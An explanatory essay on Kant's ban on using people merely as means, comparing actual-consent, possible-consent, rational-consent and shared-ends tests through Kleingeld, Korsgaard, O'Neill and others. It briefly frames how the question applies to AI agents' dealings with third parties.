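# Treating people merely as means: actual consent, possible consent, rational consent and shared ends, with their verdicts on AI agents

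## Kant's ban on using people merely as means

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) was a German philosopher who held that all moral duties rest on a single supreme principle, the categorical imperative. One version of this principle, the Formula of Humanity, includes the rule that we may use other people as means to our ends but never *merely* as means. Samuel Kerstein notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* that writers have appealed to this rule in arguments about research on human subjects, criminal punishment, terrorism, pornography and surrogate motherhood. Philosophers still disagree about what exactly it forbids. Kant explained it in two sentences about a man who borrows money on a false promise, and his readers have drawn at least four different tests from them.

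### Two commands in one formula

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), at 4:429 in the standard volume-and-page numbering, Kant tells readers to use humanity, in themselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". By "humanity" he means the capacity to set ends and to act on rational principles. For Kant, a person exists as an "end in itself", with a worth that does not depend on anyone's purposes, whereas a thing has worth only because someone wants it or can use it. He often writes of using "a person" where strictly he means the humanity in that person. Pauline Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* (2020), defends this shorthand by comparing it to saying that you are using your computer when you are running one program on it.

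The sentence contains two commands, a positive one to treat persons always as ends and the mere-means prohibition. Kant shows the difference with four examples. A man who kills himself to escape misery uses a person (himself) merely as a means, and so does a man who borrows on a false promise. A man who neglects his talents and a man who refuses to help anyone in need do not use anyone merely as a means, but they fail to further humanity as an end. Someone can therefore obey the mere-means prohibition and still behave very badly. For example, a passer-by who lets a stranger drown because he dislikes getting wet acts wrongly, but he does not use the stranger at all. Contempt and humiliation are wrong on Kant's view for the same sort of reason.

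Allen Wood, a leading Kant scholar, concludes that readers make far too much of the prohibition and that Kant's argument rests entirely on the positive command to treat humanity as an end. Kleingeld answers that Kant's division of his examples would then make no sense, because all four men in them fail to further humanity as an end, and only the prohibition separates the suicide and the false promiser from the other two. Her answer is persuasive as a reading of the text, but it doesn't address Wood's other doubt, whether anyone can derive a definite duty from the words "merely as a means".

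Kant did not think it wrong in itself to use people as means. While writing the *Groundwork*, he also lectured on natural right, and Rauscher and Westphal (2016) translated a surviving transcript as *Natural Right Course Lecture Notes by Feyerabend*. Kant told his students that a client uses a mason as a means of building a house, while the mason uses the client as a means of getting money. A servant under contract is also a means, but not a mere means, because he "must also will it". Nobody objects to such everyday arrangements, as when waiters and customers use each other to get tips and dinner.

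### What counts as using someone

An agent can use a person merely as a means only if the agent uses that person at all, so the scope of the ban depends on what counts as using someone. Benefiting from someone or reacting to them is not enough. A runner who enjoys a stranger's singing as she passes him does not use him, and a man who frowns at an unwelcome visitor does not use the visitor. Kerstein considers a simple definition on which an agent uses someone by intentionally doing something to them in order to secure an end. On this definition, a passenger who boards a bus to cross town uses the driver, but a pilot who bombs enemy soldiers, foreseeing that bystanders will die, does not use the bystanders, because he does nothing to them intentionally.

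But the simple definition covers too much. Suppose an usher sees a child about to fall through a balcony railing and pushes a spectator aside to reach the child. She has intentionally done something to the spectator for the sake of an end, yet it sounds wrong to say that she used him. He was in her way, and the rescue would have been easier without him.

Kerstein therefore adds a condition. An agent uses another person if and only if the agent intentionally does something to or with that person in order to realise an end, and intends the person's presence or participation to contribute to that end. The usher does not intend the spectator's presence or participation to contribute to her end, so she does not use the spectator. On Kleingeld's definition, one person uses another if and only if, in the practical reasoning that underlies the action, the other serves to realise or promote the agent's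 ends. The spectator serves no end in the usher's reasoning, so she does not use the spectator on this definition either.

Kleingeld gives the example of a woman at a music festival who, in the dark, sits on what she thinks is a large bag to keep out of the mud. It is actually a man in a drunken coma. By Kleingeld's definition she is not using anyone, because her reasoning does not involve a person, though an onlooker might say she is using him as a seat.

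The two definitions differ on whether an agent uses the people he tries to help. On Kerstein's definition, a physician who treats a patient to save his life uses the patient, because the treatment requires the patient's presence. The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought this implausible. On Kleingeld's definition, a passer-by who resuscitates a collapsed jogger for her own sake does not use her, because the resuscitation, not the jogger, is the means of saving her life. The difference matters because an unconscious jogger cannot agree to anything, so anyone who says that her rescuer uses her must explain why he does not use her merely as a means.

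Neither definition determines who has done wrong. A robber who shoves a bystander aside during his getaway is in the same position as the usher with respect to use, but he plainly wrongs the bystander. Japa Pallikkathayil, who reconstructs Kant's view in terms of rights and equal standing, would say the robber treats the bystander merely as a means. Kerstein objects, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means*, that this stretches the idea to cover people whom nobody has used, whereas in Kant's own examples the wrongdoer uses someone.

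Some of the trouble comes from translation. The verb in Kant's formula is *brauchen*, to use. H. J. Paton and Lewis White Beck, whose English translations shaped the discussion from the mid-twentieth century on, both wrote "treat". Kleingeld suspects that they did so because "use as an end" sounds awkward. Thomas Kingsmill Abbott's nineteenth-century translation of Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* already has "So act as to treat humanity", while several more recent translations have "use". The choice matters because "treat" is broader. I can treat a man as a thing just by regarding him as one, without getting any service out of him, and the jogger's rescuer certainly treats her in some way even if he does not use her. Kant himself writes at 4:433 that rational beings ought to "treat" themselves and others never merely as means, which is some evidence against Kleingeld's reading.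 But using a person is one way of treating them, so the two passages are consistent, and the formula itself has the narrower verb.

### The false promise

Kant's explanation of the prohibition depends on the idea of a maxim, the principle on which an agent acts, covering what the agent does and for what purpose. A maxim belongs to the agent who acts on it, unlike a moral law, which holds for everyone. The borrower's maxim in the *Groundwork* is roughly: when I think I am short of money, I will borrow some and promise to pay it back, although I know that I never will. Maxims are notoriously difficult to define precisely, and some versions of the tests do not use them.

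Kant writes that a borrower who plans to make a false promise can tell immediately that he wants to use the lender merely as a means, without the lender also "containing in himself the end" (4:429–430). Kant's reason is that the lender, in the translation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him", and so cannot himself contain the end of the action.

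Kant writes that the borrower *wants to make use* of the lender. He is describing the borrower while the man is still deliberating, before any money has changed hands, and he locates the fault in what the borrower has in mind.

The lender does *not contain the end*, meaning that he does not have it as his own. An honest borrower and his lender share an end, which is that the borrower should have the money for a while. The false promiser's lender believes that he is party to an arrangement of this kind. According to Korsgaard's *The Right to Lie* (1986), he thinks he is contributing to the borrower's temporary possession of the money, when in fact the possession is permanent. He agreed only to the temporary loan. Read by itself, the clause raises a question of fact, whether this person agreed to this use for this end.

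Kant's next phrase, *cannot possibly agree*, is stronger, but he does not say what makes agreement impossible, and "cannot" can be read in more than one way. Korsgaard takes it to mean that the lender never gets the chance to agree, because he does not know what the borrower is really proposing and so cannot accept or refuse it. Whether he would have minded does not matter. She imagines a thief who takes the very object that its owner had meant to give him. The owner may not be annoyed, but the thief has still used him as a mere means. On another reading, the lender cannot agree in the sense that nobody in his right mind can agree to be cheated, because he would have no good enough reason to. Parfit understands the passage this way, as a claim about what people could *rationally* consent to.

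In the last clause, Kant returns to the end and applies the "cannot" to it, writing that the lender *cannot contain the end* of the action. The obstacle here is a conflict between two people's purposes. The end in question has to be the borrower's proximate end, which is what he aims to bring about directly by using the lender. He aims to have the money and never repay it. His more distant goal might be to cure cancer, and the lender could fully share that. Kant's next remark gives this reading some support. He says that people who attack the freedom and property of others fail to regard them as beings who must be able to contain the end of the very same action. It is debatable, though, whether a thief uses the owner at all.

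Four tests come out of the passage:

- Actual consent: an agent uses someone merely as a means if the person has not really agreed, freely and knowing how and for what the agent will use them.
- Possible consent: an agent uses someone merely as a means if the person has no real chance to agree or refuse, so that a refusal would not stop or change the act.
- Rational consent: an agent uses someone merely as a means if the person would not have sufficient reason to agree, whether or not they do agree.
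- Shared ends: an agent uses someone merely as a means if the person could not also pursue the end for which the agent uses them.

The ordinary false promise fails all four tests, so it cannot be used to choose between them. Suppose instead that the lender is a rich uncle who would happily have given his nephew the money, had the nephew asked. The uncle has still not agreed to a gift, and the lie has still denied him the chance to refuse one, so the nephew fails the tests of actual and possible consent. But the uncle might have had sufficient reason to agree, so the nephew may well pass the rational consent test. Nothing in the uncle's own plans would have stopped him from making the nephew's end his own, so the nephew may also pass the shared ends test if "could" means only that the two men's purposes are compatible.

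### What consent does, and when it is valid

Consent can change what other people may do. A surgeon who cuts into a patient without her consent commits assault, but she can release him from the duty not to cut by agreeing to the operation. Such a duty is consent-sensitive. Other duties may be consent-insensitive, meaning that the person to whom they are owed cannot waive them. Melissa Fahmy (2023), in *Never Merely as a Means*, argues that the mere-means prohibition covers both kinds, and that consent matters only where acting without it would violate a consent-sensitive duty. If she is right, no test based on consent alone can cover the whole prohibition.

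Not all consent has this power. Kerstein counts consent as voluntary only if nobody coerces the person, and as informed only if the person understands how and for what purpose the other will use them. Kleingeld adds that the person must be competent and mature enough to decide, and must know what the use will require of them. She calls agreement spurious if it results from deceit, manipulation or misunderstanding. On her reading, Kant's servants could also withdraw their consent and end the contract. She leaves open some practical questions, including whether consent must always be explicit and whether agreeing to a general policy means agreeing to each application of it.

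These conditions apply directly to the actual consent test. They matter less to the rational consent test, which does not require anyone to consent. That test depends on the balance of reasons, and a person may have sufficient reason to agree to something they in fact refuse.

### Absolute or outweighable

Kant wrote that we must never use people merely as means. For him this is an absolute constraint, which holds even when breaking it would bring about the best result. For example, a surgeon may not take a healthy man's organs against his will to save five dying patients, or any larger number.

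Many philosophers accept Kant's constraint but deny that it is absolute. Some hold, for example, that we may use one person, who gets no say, if that is the only way to save a million people from a nuclear fire. They treat the prohibition as *pro tanto*, meaning that there is always a strong moral reason against using someone merely as a means, but a stronger reason can outweigh it. Kerstein recommends revising Kant's principle along these lines. Kleingeld considers this a significant departure from Kant and wants an account of "merely as a means" precise enough for the absolute version to stand.

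How hard it is to defend an absolute prohibition depends on the test for using someone merely as a means. Kerstein describes a man attacked by two muggers who shoves one into the other and escapes. The mugger he shoves cannot prevent this use of him by objecting, so by the possible consent test the victim has used the mugger merely as a means. If the prohibition is absolute, the victim has done wrong, which hardly anyone will believe. A defender can add an exemption for people who are stopping someone from using them, or others, merely as means. That clears the victim but makes the test clumsier. The exemption doesn't cover the case of the nuclear fire, where the one person has attacked nobody, and there the defender of an absolute rule has to accept the deaths.

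### Three kinds of conduct by AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, buying things or running code, to complete a task for its principal, the person or organisation whose instructions it acts on. Three kinds of conduct raise the question of whether an agent treats people merely as means. First, it may affect third parties, meaning anyone other than its principal, for example by writing to strangers or using information about them. Kerstein leaves open whether using data about someone's social media activity amounts to using the person. Second, it may give people tasks, for example by hiring someone to run an errand that software cannot. Third, it may influence people's choices without asking them, through what it shows them and how it words a suggestion.

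## Actual consent, or whether the person agreed to this use

Under the simplest of the four tests, one person uses another merely as a means if the other has not consented to that use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this proposal to the American philosophers Robert Nozick (1974) and T. M. Scanlon (2008). For example, a surgeon who secretly takes a patient's kidney for someone else uses that patient merely as a means.

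Strictly, this proposal covers only cases in which consent is missing. A natural addition is the converse, that she does not use him merely as a means if he consents freely, knowing what she wants from him. Kleingeld calls the combined view the "bare actual consent" account because it depends only on whether the person agreed, not on how the agent reasons.

The converse explains much of the test's appeal. If a man knows how a woman will use him and for what purpose, and he freely agrees, it is hard to see how she could be *merely* using him. The test also leaves the decision to him, so nobody else has to work out what would be good for him or what a sensible person in his place would accept.

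Medical research already follows a similar rule. Codes such as the Belmont Report, an American statement of principles for research on human subjects, require informed consent. Researchers must tell potential subjects what a study involves and may enrol only those who then volunteer. A researcher who secretly enrols a patient in a harmless and valuable trial breaks this rule even if the patient would gladly have joined. Many people believe that the rule comes from Kant, and the actual consent test matches it better than a test of what patients would have reason to accept. This match gives the actual consent test only modest support, since one could also defend informed consent as a way to protect patients from harm or keep the public's trust.

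People often say yes because someone has deceived or manipulated them. Such agreement does not count as consent, though it may be hard to recognise in practice. Some critics say the test forbids too much. It would rule out rescuing an unconscious jogger, who cannot consent, or using a stranger's shadow to keep the sun out of one's eyes without his agreement. Kleingeld, however, abandoned the bare account because of a case in which it permits a use it should forbid.

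### The dictator and the willing victim

Kleingeld imagines a dictator who is exterminating an ethnic group. The dictator selects several of its members for dangerous medical experiments that promise to benefit the rest of humanity. One of them is a radical act-utilitarian, someone who believes that the right act is always the one with the best overall consequences. He is convinced that the experiments will help enough people to justify his agony, and he genuinely consents. The dictator assumes that none of her victims consent and does not care whether they do. She laughs with contempt when she hears that he does.

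On the bare account, she uses every victim except him merely as a means. Yet she does the same thing to each of them, for the same reason and end, and would have done it to him even if he had begged her to stop. His consent doesn't affect what she does, so it is odd to say it makes her way of using him any better. Kleingeld has the same worry about a slave who happens to agree to a particular task.

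A defender of the bare account could accept the odd result and say that perhaps the volunteer has given up his own complaint, but the dictator is still a monster who wrongs everyone else in the room. Scanlon's distinction between acting wrongly and revealing a faulty attitude could support this reply.

The reply assumes that consent can release someone who takes no notice of it. *Consent, uptake, and wronging* reports that most philosophers who write about consent seem to agree, but argues for the opposite view. On that view, consent gives permission only if the person who receives it gives it a role in deciding what to do. The dictator gives the volunteer's consent no such role, so she gets no permission from it.

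The example is therefore less decisive than it first looks, because a reader who thinks consent counts even when the person acting doesn't know about it can resist it. But Kleingeld needs only the narrower claim that the dictator uses the volunteer *merely* as a means, not that he still has a complaint. That claim is about how the dictator acts, and it is hard to deny that the dictator acts towards him exactly as she acts towards the others.

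Research ethics also supports her here. Researchers have a duty to obtain informed consent, following procedures designed to make sure that subjects understand the study and take part voluntarily. If they enrol people without asking, they have failed in this duty, even if they later learn that everyone was willing.

### Kleingeld's three conditions

Kleingeld's own account keeps actual consent but gives it a different place. An agent uses another person merely as a means if and only if:

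1. she uses the person as a means to her ends,
2. she does not, as a matter of moral principle, make this use conditional on the person's consent, and
3. the consent in question is the person's genuine actual consent to this use, in this manner and for this end.

The account is agent-focused, meaning that the test looks at the agent's reasoning and the place that the other person's consent has in it.

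Kleingeld's definition of use depends only on the agent's own reasoning, so it leaves a good deal of ordinary coercion outside the ban. A police officer who lawfully arrests escaped convicts does not use them, because the arrest is her objective and not a means to something further. But an officer who frames an innocent man to prevent a riot uses him merely as a means.

Theft is a harder case for this definition. Fahmy objects that a thief who never thinks about the owner does not use the owner under this definition, although Kant gives attacks on property as an example of using people merely as means. In *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, a reply to several critics, Kleingeld (2024) answers that a person's property is so closely tied to the person that anyone who takes it for his own purposes uses its owner, just as he would by taking a kidney. This answer fits Kant's view of property but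 is harder to reconcile with Kleingeld's definition of use, since a thief may be thinking only about what he is stealing. She would have to say that reasoning about something that belongs to another person is enough to count as using that person.

*The Use of the Formula of Humanity* raises another objection to limiting the mere-means prohibition to cases of use. Kant's formula has a single verb, "use", for both of its commands. If that verb limits the prohibition to people we use, it should also limit the command to treat people as ends, and the formula would impose no positive duties towards anyone else, such as a drowning stranger. Kleingeld allows that "treating" or "regarding" may be the better word for the positive command, because Kant also describes it as promoting humanity and his examples of it do not involve use. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that she reads the verb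 literally in the prohibition and loosely in the positive command.

**A condition of principle.** I may use a thing I own however I like, but whether I may use a person is not entirely up to me, because his freedom limits mine. Kleingeld concludes that an agent must treat the other's consent as a limit on what she may do. If he refuses, she has to find other acceptable means, put off her end or give it up (unless morality requires her to pursue it). She need not state this condition every time she acts. Kant does not include it in his examples of good maxims, and Kleingeld describes it as a general condition on the agent's reasoning.

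Giving people what they want does not satisfy the condition. A slave master who lets his slaves rest during the hottest part of the day still uses them merely as means, because the decision is his alone. If he adopted the principle of using them only when they agreed, they would in effect stop being his slaves. In her 2024 reply, Kleingeld connects this to Kant's republicanism, a political tradition in which freedom means not being subject to another person's arbitrary power. On this view, the prohibition mainly forbids taking power over other people and using them at one's own discretion, rather than having instrumental attitudes towards them.

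The third condition requires consent to the particular use, which is narrower than the agent's maxim. Kleingeld illustrates the difference with an employer whose maxim is to offer fair terms to everyone she hires. A potential employee may wholeheartedly approve of this maxim without entitling her to his labour, since he may still not want the job if another firm pays better or offers more pleasant work.

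This also separates her account from readings that require only a maxim others *could* accept. Others could easily accept the fair employer's maxim, but the employer still may not put anyone to work until they have agreed.

On Kleingeld's account, a person can be used merely as a means even if they ought to have agreed. Kant thought that everyone has a duty to help others, so an egoist may be morally required to give to a good cause. Someone who tricks him into giving still uses him merely as a means. A defender of rational consent, by contrast, might excuse the trick by arguing that the egoist had sufficient reason to give.

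### The evidence in Kant's texts

Kleingeld offers this as an interpretation of Kant as well as a moral principle. Her evidence begins with the order of Kant's two sentences about the false promise. Kant first writes that the borrower wants to use the lender without the lender "at the same time containing in himself the end". He then adds that the lender *cannot possibly* agree. According to Kleingeld, Kant is reporting in the first sentence that actual consent is missing, and explaining in the second that it is missing because the borrower has hidden his real end. The structure is like that of "He didn't come to the wedding, because he couldn't get out of prison." The speaker is reporting the man's absence and mentions prison only to explain it.

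If this is right, the many readers who base a test on the words "cannot possibly" have mistaken Kant's explanation for his criterion. Kleingeld points out that the phrase fits her reading anyway, since people who cannot consent do not consent.

The weak point is that Kant's first sentence mentions containing an end but not consent. Samuel Kahn's *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* treats these as two related but distinct conditions. Kleingeld connects them by observing that a lender who agrees to an honest borrower's request adopts the borrower's end. That explains the example but does not show that Kant thought the two always go together, so his sentence is compatible with an actual consent test but does not require one.

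The Feyerabend lectures are more direct. Kant says there that a servant "must also will it", which ties the contrast between ends and mere means to what a particular person actually wills. But the source is a student's record of a lecture, and it deals with contracts, where actual agreement is bound to matter.

Kleingeld also collects passages from Kant's *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). In them, using a servant requires a contract in which both parties declare their will together. While the contract lasts, the employer may use the servant directly as a means without violating his standing as a person. Kant applies the same requirement whenever one person wants to use another's powers or property. A supposed loan without the lender's genuine consent is misappropriation. This point is especially useful to Kleingeld because the false promise is also made to get a loan.

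These passages show that Kant often required actual consent, but they do not establish the clause about moral principle, since an employer can sign a contract for any reason. Kleingeld bases that clause on the *Groundwork*, where Kant restates the Formula of Humanity by saying that rational beings must serve as a "limiting condition" on the ends we choose (4:436). Kant is explicitly discussing maxims there, so the passage is good evidence that the formula governs how people reason as well as what they do.

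Kahn argues that neither actual nor possible consent can be the test Kant had in mind, because Kant believed that people can agree to let others use them merely as means. Kant condemned servility, in which someone accepts being a mere instrument of other people's purposes. He also held that two people who have sex outside marriage use each other merely as means, and such sex can be consensual. Kahn adds that Kant's view of sex, even if mistaken, shows that actual consent was not his test.

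This is a serious problem for Kleingeld's interpretation, because she offers necessary and sufficient conditions. If each member of an unmarried couple would stop at once, on principle, if the other were unwilling, then by her definition neither uses the other merely as a means. Kant thinks that both do. Kleingeld does say that duties to oneself limit what people may agree to, and that others must not ask them to agree to degrading uses. This could explain why Kant thought the couple were acting wrongly, but not why he thought they were using each other merely as means.

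This objection is weaker against the account as a moral principle. Few people now share Kant's premise that the natural purpose of sex is procreation, and his verdicts on particular cases are a poor guide to what his principle implies. Kleingeld notes that he was defending the enslavement of indigenous Americans and Africans around the time he wrote the *Groundwork*. Kahn's example of the servile person is harder to set aside, because such people exist and do agree to let others use them badly.

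### A dictator who takes only volunteers

Kleingeld anticipated one way around her account. Suppose the dictator experiments only on people who consent, because she finds this perversely funny. Her use of them is now conditional on their consent in the sense that she leaves everyone else alone. But she is following a whim, and if her mood changed she might pick the people who protest most loudly. Kleingeld concludes that the dictator still uses her victims merely as means.

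Claudia Blöser's *On the Limits of Actual Consent* (2024) describes a more calculating dictator, whose maxim is to experiment only on people who consent. The dictator is confident that enough act-utilitarians will volunteer to fill her laboratory. Blöser thinks that this dictator plainly uses her subjects merely as means, and that Kleingeld's account cannot support this verdict because the maxim contains the consent condition. Blöser argues that a person can actually consent to such treatment, so actual consent cannot be enough to make it permissible.

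Kleingeld replies that the objection leaves out the words "as a matter of moral principle". The dictator restricts herself to volunteers because they offer the least resistance, not because she values persons as ends in themselves. If she valued them that way, she would not be a genocidal dictator. Kleingeld also denies ever having held that consent is enough to make an action permissible.

The reply succeeds against the case as Blöser describes it, because a dictator who wanted convenience would have no reason to spare the unwilling if too few people volunteered. But the clause requires more than reliably stopping when people refuse. An agent who stopped every time because she feared prison would still be acting from self-interest.

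That makes the account very demanding. A researcher might obtain full and informed consent from every volunteer only because her hospital's ethics board would otherwise close her laboratory. Even if she treats the volunteers exactly as a conscientious colleague would, on Kleingeld's definition she uses them all merely as means. Kleingeld accepts a similar result for a would-be hero who revives a jogger only to become famous, but she softens it by holding that the rescue is still permissible. Even so, the volunteers might be surprised to hear that anyone had used them merely as means. A defender of actual consent has to choose between this result and the bare account's verdict on the first dictator. Kleingeld's choice seems better only if "merely as a means" describes an agent's reasoning more than what happens to the other person.

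The clause also doesn't cover a scientist who runs lethal experiments on willing act-utilitarians and would, on sincere principle, release anyone who refused. Kleingeld's remark about genocidal dictators does not apply to her. A separate rule does apply, which is that it is wrong to ask people to consent to something one knows they ought not to accept, and that their consent does not remove one's own responsibility for the project. So Kleingeld can condemn the scientist, but it is not clear that she can do so on the ground that the scientist uses people merely as means. Blöser raises a related worry about people who agree to work in sweatshops, and Kleingeld answers that their consent is not genuine.

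### Explicit consent and general policies

Kleingeld leaves open questions about explicit consent and general policies, and much of everyday life depends on the answers. A bus driver, for example, has not agreed to carry each passenger individually. If every use needed its own agreement, a passenger who boarded without asking would be using the driver merely as a means, which is absurd. The natural solution is that the driver agreed to carry passengers in general when he took the job.

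It is less clear how far such an agreement extends. A patient might sign a hospital form allowing researchers to use her leftover blood, which then goes to a study for a weapons manufacturer. Kleingeld requires the person to know which end she will serve and how, and a vague form hardly meets that requirement. But the bus driver doesn't know where his passengers are going or why, and one of them may be on his way to rob a bank. The test could require knowledge of only the proximate end, which for the passenger is getting across town. The passenger would then pass, but the hospital might too, if the form described the laboratory work accurately and left out the customer. Philosophers disagree about how detailed the information has to be, and the actual consent test cannot settle such cases until they have an answer.

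Whether someone has explicitly consented depends on what consent is, which is disputed. According to Räty's *The Value of Uptake* (2024), defenders of "mental" views think the right attitude is enough for consent, while defenders of "behavioural" views think something more is necessary, such as telling the other person. Schaber's *Giving Consent* (2025) addresses the narrower question of what makes an act an act of consent, and argues that the person must believe she is giving someone permission by performing it. On this view, a nod could count as consent, but not if the person nodded only to be polite and had no idea that she was permitting anything.

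Kleingeld's account does not depend on settling this dispute, but it raises a difficulty for the mental view, because an agent cannot make her conduct depend on an attitude she cannot detect. Even if consent is only a private attitude, she needs some sign of it before she acts, and silence is a poor sign. Kahn points out that people sometimes consent tacitly, by not protesting, but that the mere appearance of tacit consent cannot satisfy an actual consent test. Someone may be silent because he is frightened or has not understood the question. Kleingeld holds the agent responsible for finding out whether the other person consents, so an agent who ignores visible signs of reluctance cannot excuse herself by saying she believed he had agreed.

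## Possible consent, or whether the person could have refused

A frightened person may agree to almost anything, so her agreement shows little about how someone has treated her unless she could also have refused. Defenders of the possible consent test therefore hold that an agent uses someone merely as a means if that person has no real chance to refuse, whatever she says or feels about it.

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill set out the test in a 1985 article, later reprinted in a book of her essays as *Between Consenting Adults* (1990). She begins with two popular ideals, that we should treat other people as persons and that we should not use them, and thinks most agreement about them is shallow. A customer can be impersonal with a salesperson without wronging him, and a charming seducer can use someone very badly, so people who take the ideals to be a matter of tone and manner are mistaken.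 O'Neill also rejects actual consent as the standard, because it is often unclear what a person has agreed to. Someone may accept a plan under one description without knowing about the feature that matters morally.

### The chance to say no

O'Neill holds that people can consent to a proposal only if they could also dissent from it. They can dissent only if withholding their consent would prevent or change the act.

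Asking for someone's consent is not enough to meet this condition. *Defending the possible consent interpretation from actual attacks* (Kahn 2014) discusses a murderer who asks whether he may shoot you, hears you say no, and shoots. Japa Pallikkathayil, a critic of the test, thinks this murderer satisfies it because he gave you a chance to signal dissent. Kahn replies that it is unclear whether anyone defends a test this weak. O'Neill holds that someone who carries on after a clear "no" has taken away the other person's real chance to refuse.

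Deception prevents a person from refusing by hiding what is being done to him. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an appliance repairer tricks a customer into authorising an expensive repair. The customer can accept or decline her offer to mend a broken refrigerator for a fee. But she is lying to him about the refrigerator to get his money, and he can't refuse that because he doesn't know it is happening. If he did know, she would not be deceiving him. O'Neill thinks that deceivers usually reveal parts of their plan that suggest a purpose the victim could agree to, and hide their actual purpose.

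The customer might still decide that the repair costs too much and send the repairer away with nothing. In one sense, his refusal would stop her from using him. A defender of the test has to say that he would only be declining a repair and would escape the fraud by luck. That seems right, but it means that the person must know what he would be stopping, as well as have the power to stop it.

A mugger, by contrast, may hide nothing. He points a gun at you and says he will hurt you unless you hand over your money. You understand the proposal, but you can't prevent the robbery by withholding your consent, because he will then take your wallet by force. Your refusal would change what he does, probably for the worse, so O'Neill's phrase "avert or modify" can't cover every change. A refusal has to be able to prevent the use itself, or change it into something you are willing to accept.

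O'Neill also thinks that people's circumstances can take away their ability to refuse before anyone makes them an offer. If pimps control a prostitute and social ostracism leaves her dependent on them, she may have been coerced into what looks like an agreement between consenting adults, even if her client did not coerce her. O'Neill doubts that any single set of requirements guarantees genuine consent in all circumstances. This makes her test more realistic but harder to apply, since an agent may have to know a good deal about someone's life to judge whether that person could have refused.

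### Acts to which nobody can assent

Korsgaard, an American philosopher, asks whether the nature of the act makes assent impossible. Suppose a man asks to borrow money and falsely promises to repay it next week. The lender knows he is lying but gives him the money anyway because she wants him to have it. She is neither ignorant nor powerless, so it is hard to say she had no chance to refuse.

Korsgaard argues that a lender who knows the promise is false still can't accept it. If she tells the borrower to stop talking nonsense and take the money, she is giving him a handout. If she says nothing, she is only pretending to accept his promise. Either way, her knowledge makes the transaction different from the one he was attempting.

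The general test is to suppose that the other person fully understands your plan and can prevent it. If that would make your act impossible, nobody can assent to it. An act therefore fails the test if its nature and effectiveness depend on the other person's ignorance or powerlessness. Every lie fails, because a lie deceives only someone who doesn't know it is a lie.

One objection is that people can agree in advance to be lied to. Korsgaard answers that a patient who tells her doctor not to reveal a fatal illness, even if she asks, is agreeing to remain uninformed rather than to be deceived. If she later does ask, she can't be certain that the answer is true. This answer is not entirely convincing, because volunteers in a psychology experiment might agree that the researchers may mislead them about some detail, and still believe the misleading instruction when it comes. They would have agreed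 to be deceived without knowing what the deception was, and it would still have worked.

The test relies on a distinction between persons and tools. On Korsgaard's reading of Kant, a person decides for herself whether to contribute to an end, whereas a tool is only a link in a chain of causes that someone else has started. The false promiser works out what belief will lead the lender to hand over the money and then produces that belief in her, using her as a tool. By the same reasoning, according to Korsgaard, even tidying up an anecdote to be sure of getting the reaction we want can be an attempt to control other people without appealing to their reason.

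### Why defenders prefer impossibility to absence

Defenders of possible consent give two main reasons for not simply asking whether the person agreed. The first is that someone can appear to agree without really consenting. The mugger's victim may say "yes, take it", and the repairer's customer may sign a form, but neither has permitted what is being done to them.

As Kleingeld points out, an actual consent test can deal with this problem by counting only genuine consent. But whether consent is genuine depends largely on whether the person could have refused, so a sensible actual consent test already includes something like a possible consent test. The remaining disagreement is about whether the person must also say yes.

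The other reason is that the wrongness of an act should not depend on what its victim happens to want. Korsgaard rejects any test based on what would annoy the victim because it is too subjective. She points out that Kant makes a similar complaint about the Golden Rule in a footnote to the false promise passage, where he says that many people would gladly agree that others need not help them if that excused them from helping others. O'Neill argues more generally that if people's wants matter fundamentally, consent matters only derivatively. We could then stop asking for people's consent whenever we had better evidence of what they wanted.

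Suppose a man messages his neighbour that he will borrow her ladder at noon unless she tells him not to. She reads the message and doesn't reply. She could have stopped him with one word, so under the possible consent test he has not used her merely as a means. It is less clear that she actually consented. According to *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, the appearance of tacit consent can be enough for possible consent if the agent's maxim leaves room for a refusal. People who think explicit agreement is too much to ask in everyday life will see this as an advantage of the test, but it will worry those who think the neighbour's silence might mean only that she dislikes arguments.

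### Organs taken by force

Kleingeld argues that Korsgaard's test misses an important class of violent acts. Suppose a surgeon kills a healthy man and uses his organs to save five patients. A radical altruist might volunteer for this, and the surgeon would still be using his organs to save five others. Unlike a false promise, then, the act does not by its nature rule out consent. So, by this test, the surgeon seems not to use the man merely as a means, even if he begs her to stop. Kant would hardly have accepted this, since he condemned even having one's own tooth removed to be transplanted into someone else's mouth.

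The best reply uses Korsgaard's remark that "you cannot wrest from me what I freely give to you". It describes the surgeon as taking organs by force from a man who can't stop her, rather than as just removing them. He can't assent to that, because if he had the power to stop her and chose not to use it, he would in a sense be giving her the organs. On this description, the donor's willingness changes what the act is, just as the lender's knowledge does.

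But the reply works only if "taking organs by force" is the right description of what the surgeon is doing, and the choice between the two descriptions is not obvious. A surgeon might neither know nor care whether the man on the table is willing. Her plan would work equally well if he were, so it doesn't clearly depend on his powerlessness. A defender could answer that she is prepared to override him if he objects, which is enough to make her act one of force. That is plausible, but then her plan is wrong because his refusal would not stop her, which is O'Neill's test rather than Korsgaard's. O'Neill's test covers forced organ removal without this argument, because a man strapped to an operating table can't avert or modify what she does.

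### Consent to the agent's maxim

O'Neill and another Kantian philosopher, Thomas Hill, also describe a version of the test that requires the other person to be able to consent to the agent's maxim. In a passage that Kleingeld quotes, O'Neill writes that to use another as a mere means is to act "on a maxim that the other cannot also adopt". For O'Neill, this amounts to acting on a maxim that one can't also will as a universal law. Hill adds that it doesn't matter whether the other person happens to adopt the agent's end.

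This version differs from Korsgaard's because the same maxim can lead to many acts. A man might tell a friend that he is busy on Saturday when he is planning a treat for her. She can't assent to the lie while it deceives her, but she could easily adopt his maxim of giving his friends pleasure. According to Kahn, O'Neill applies her test only to such fundamental maxims, because we can't make it possible for others to consent to every aspect of what we propose.

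Kleingeld objects that the maxim version of the test covers too much. Suppose your maxim is never to help anyone in need, and you let a stranger drown although you could easily save her. O'Neill applies the test to everyone an action affects, which includes the stranger. She wants help, so she can't agree to your maxim. The test therefore implies that you are using her merely as a means, although you are not using her at all.

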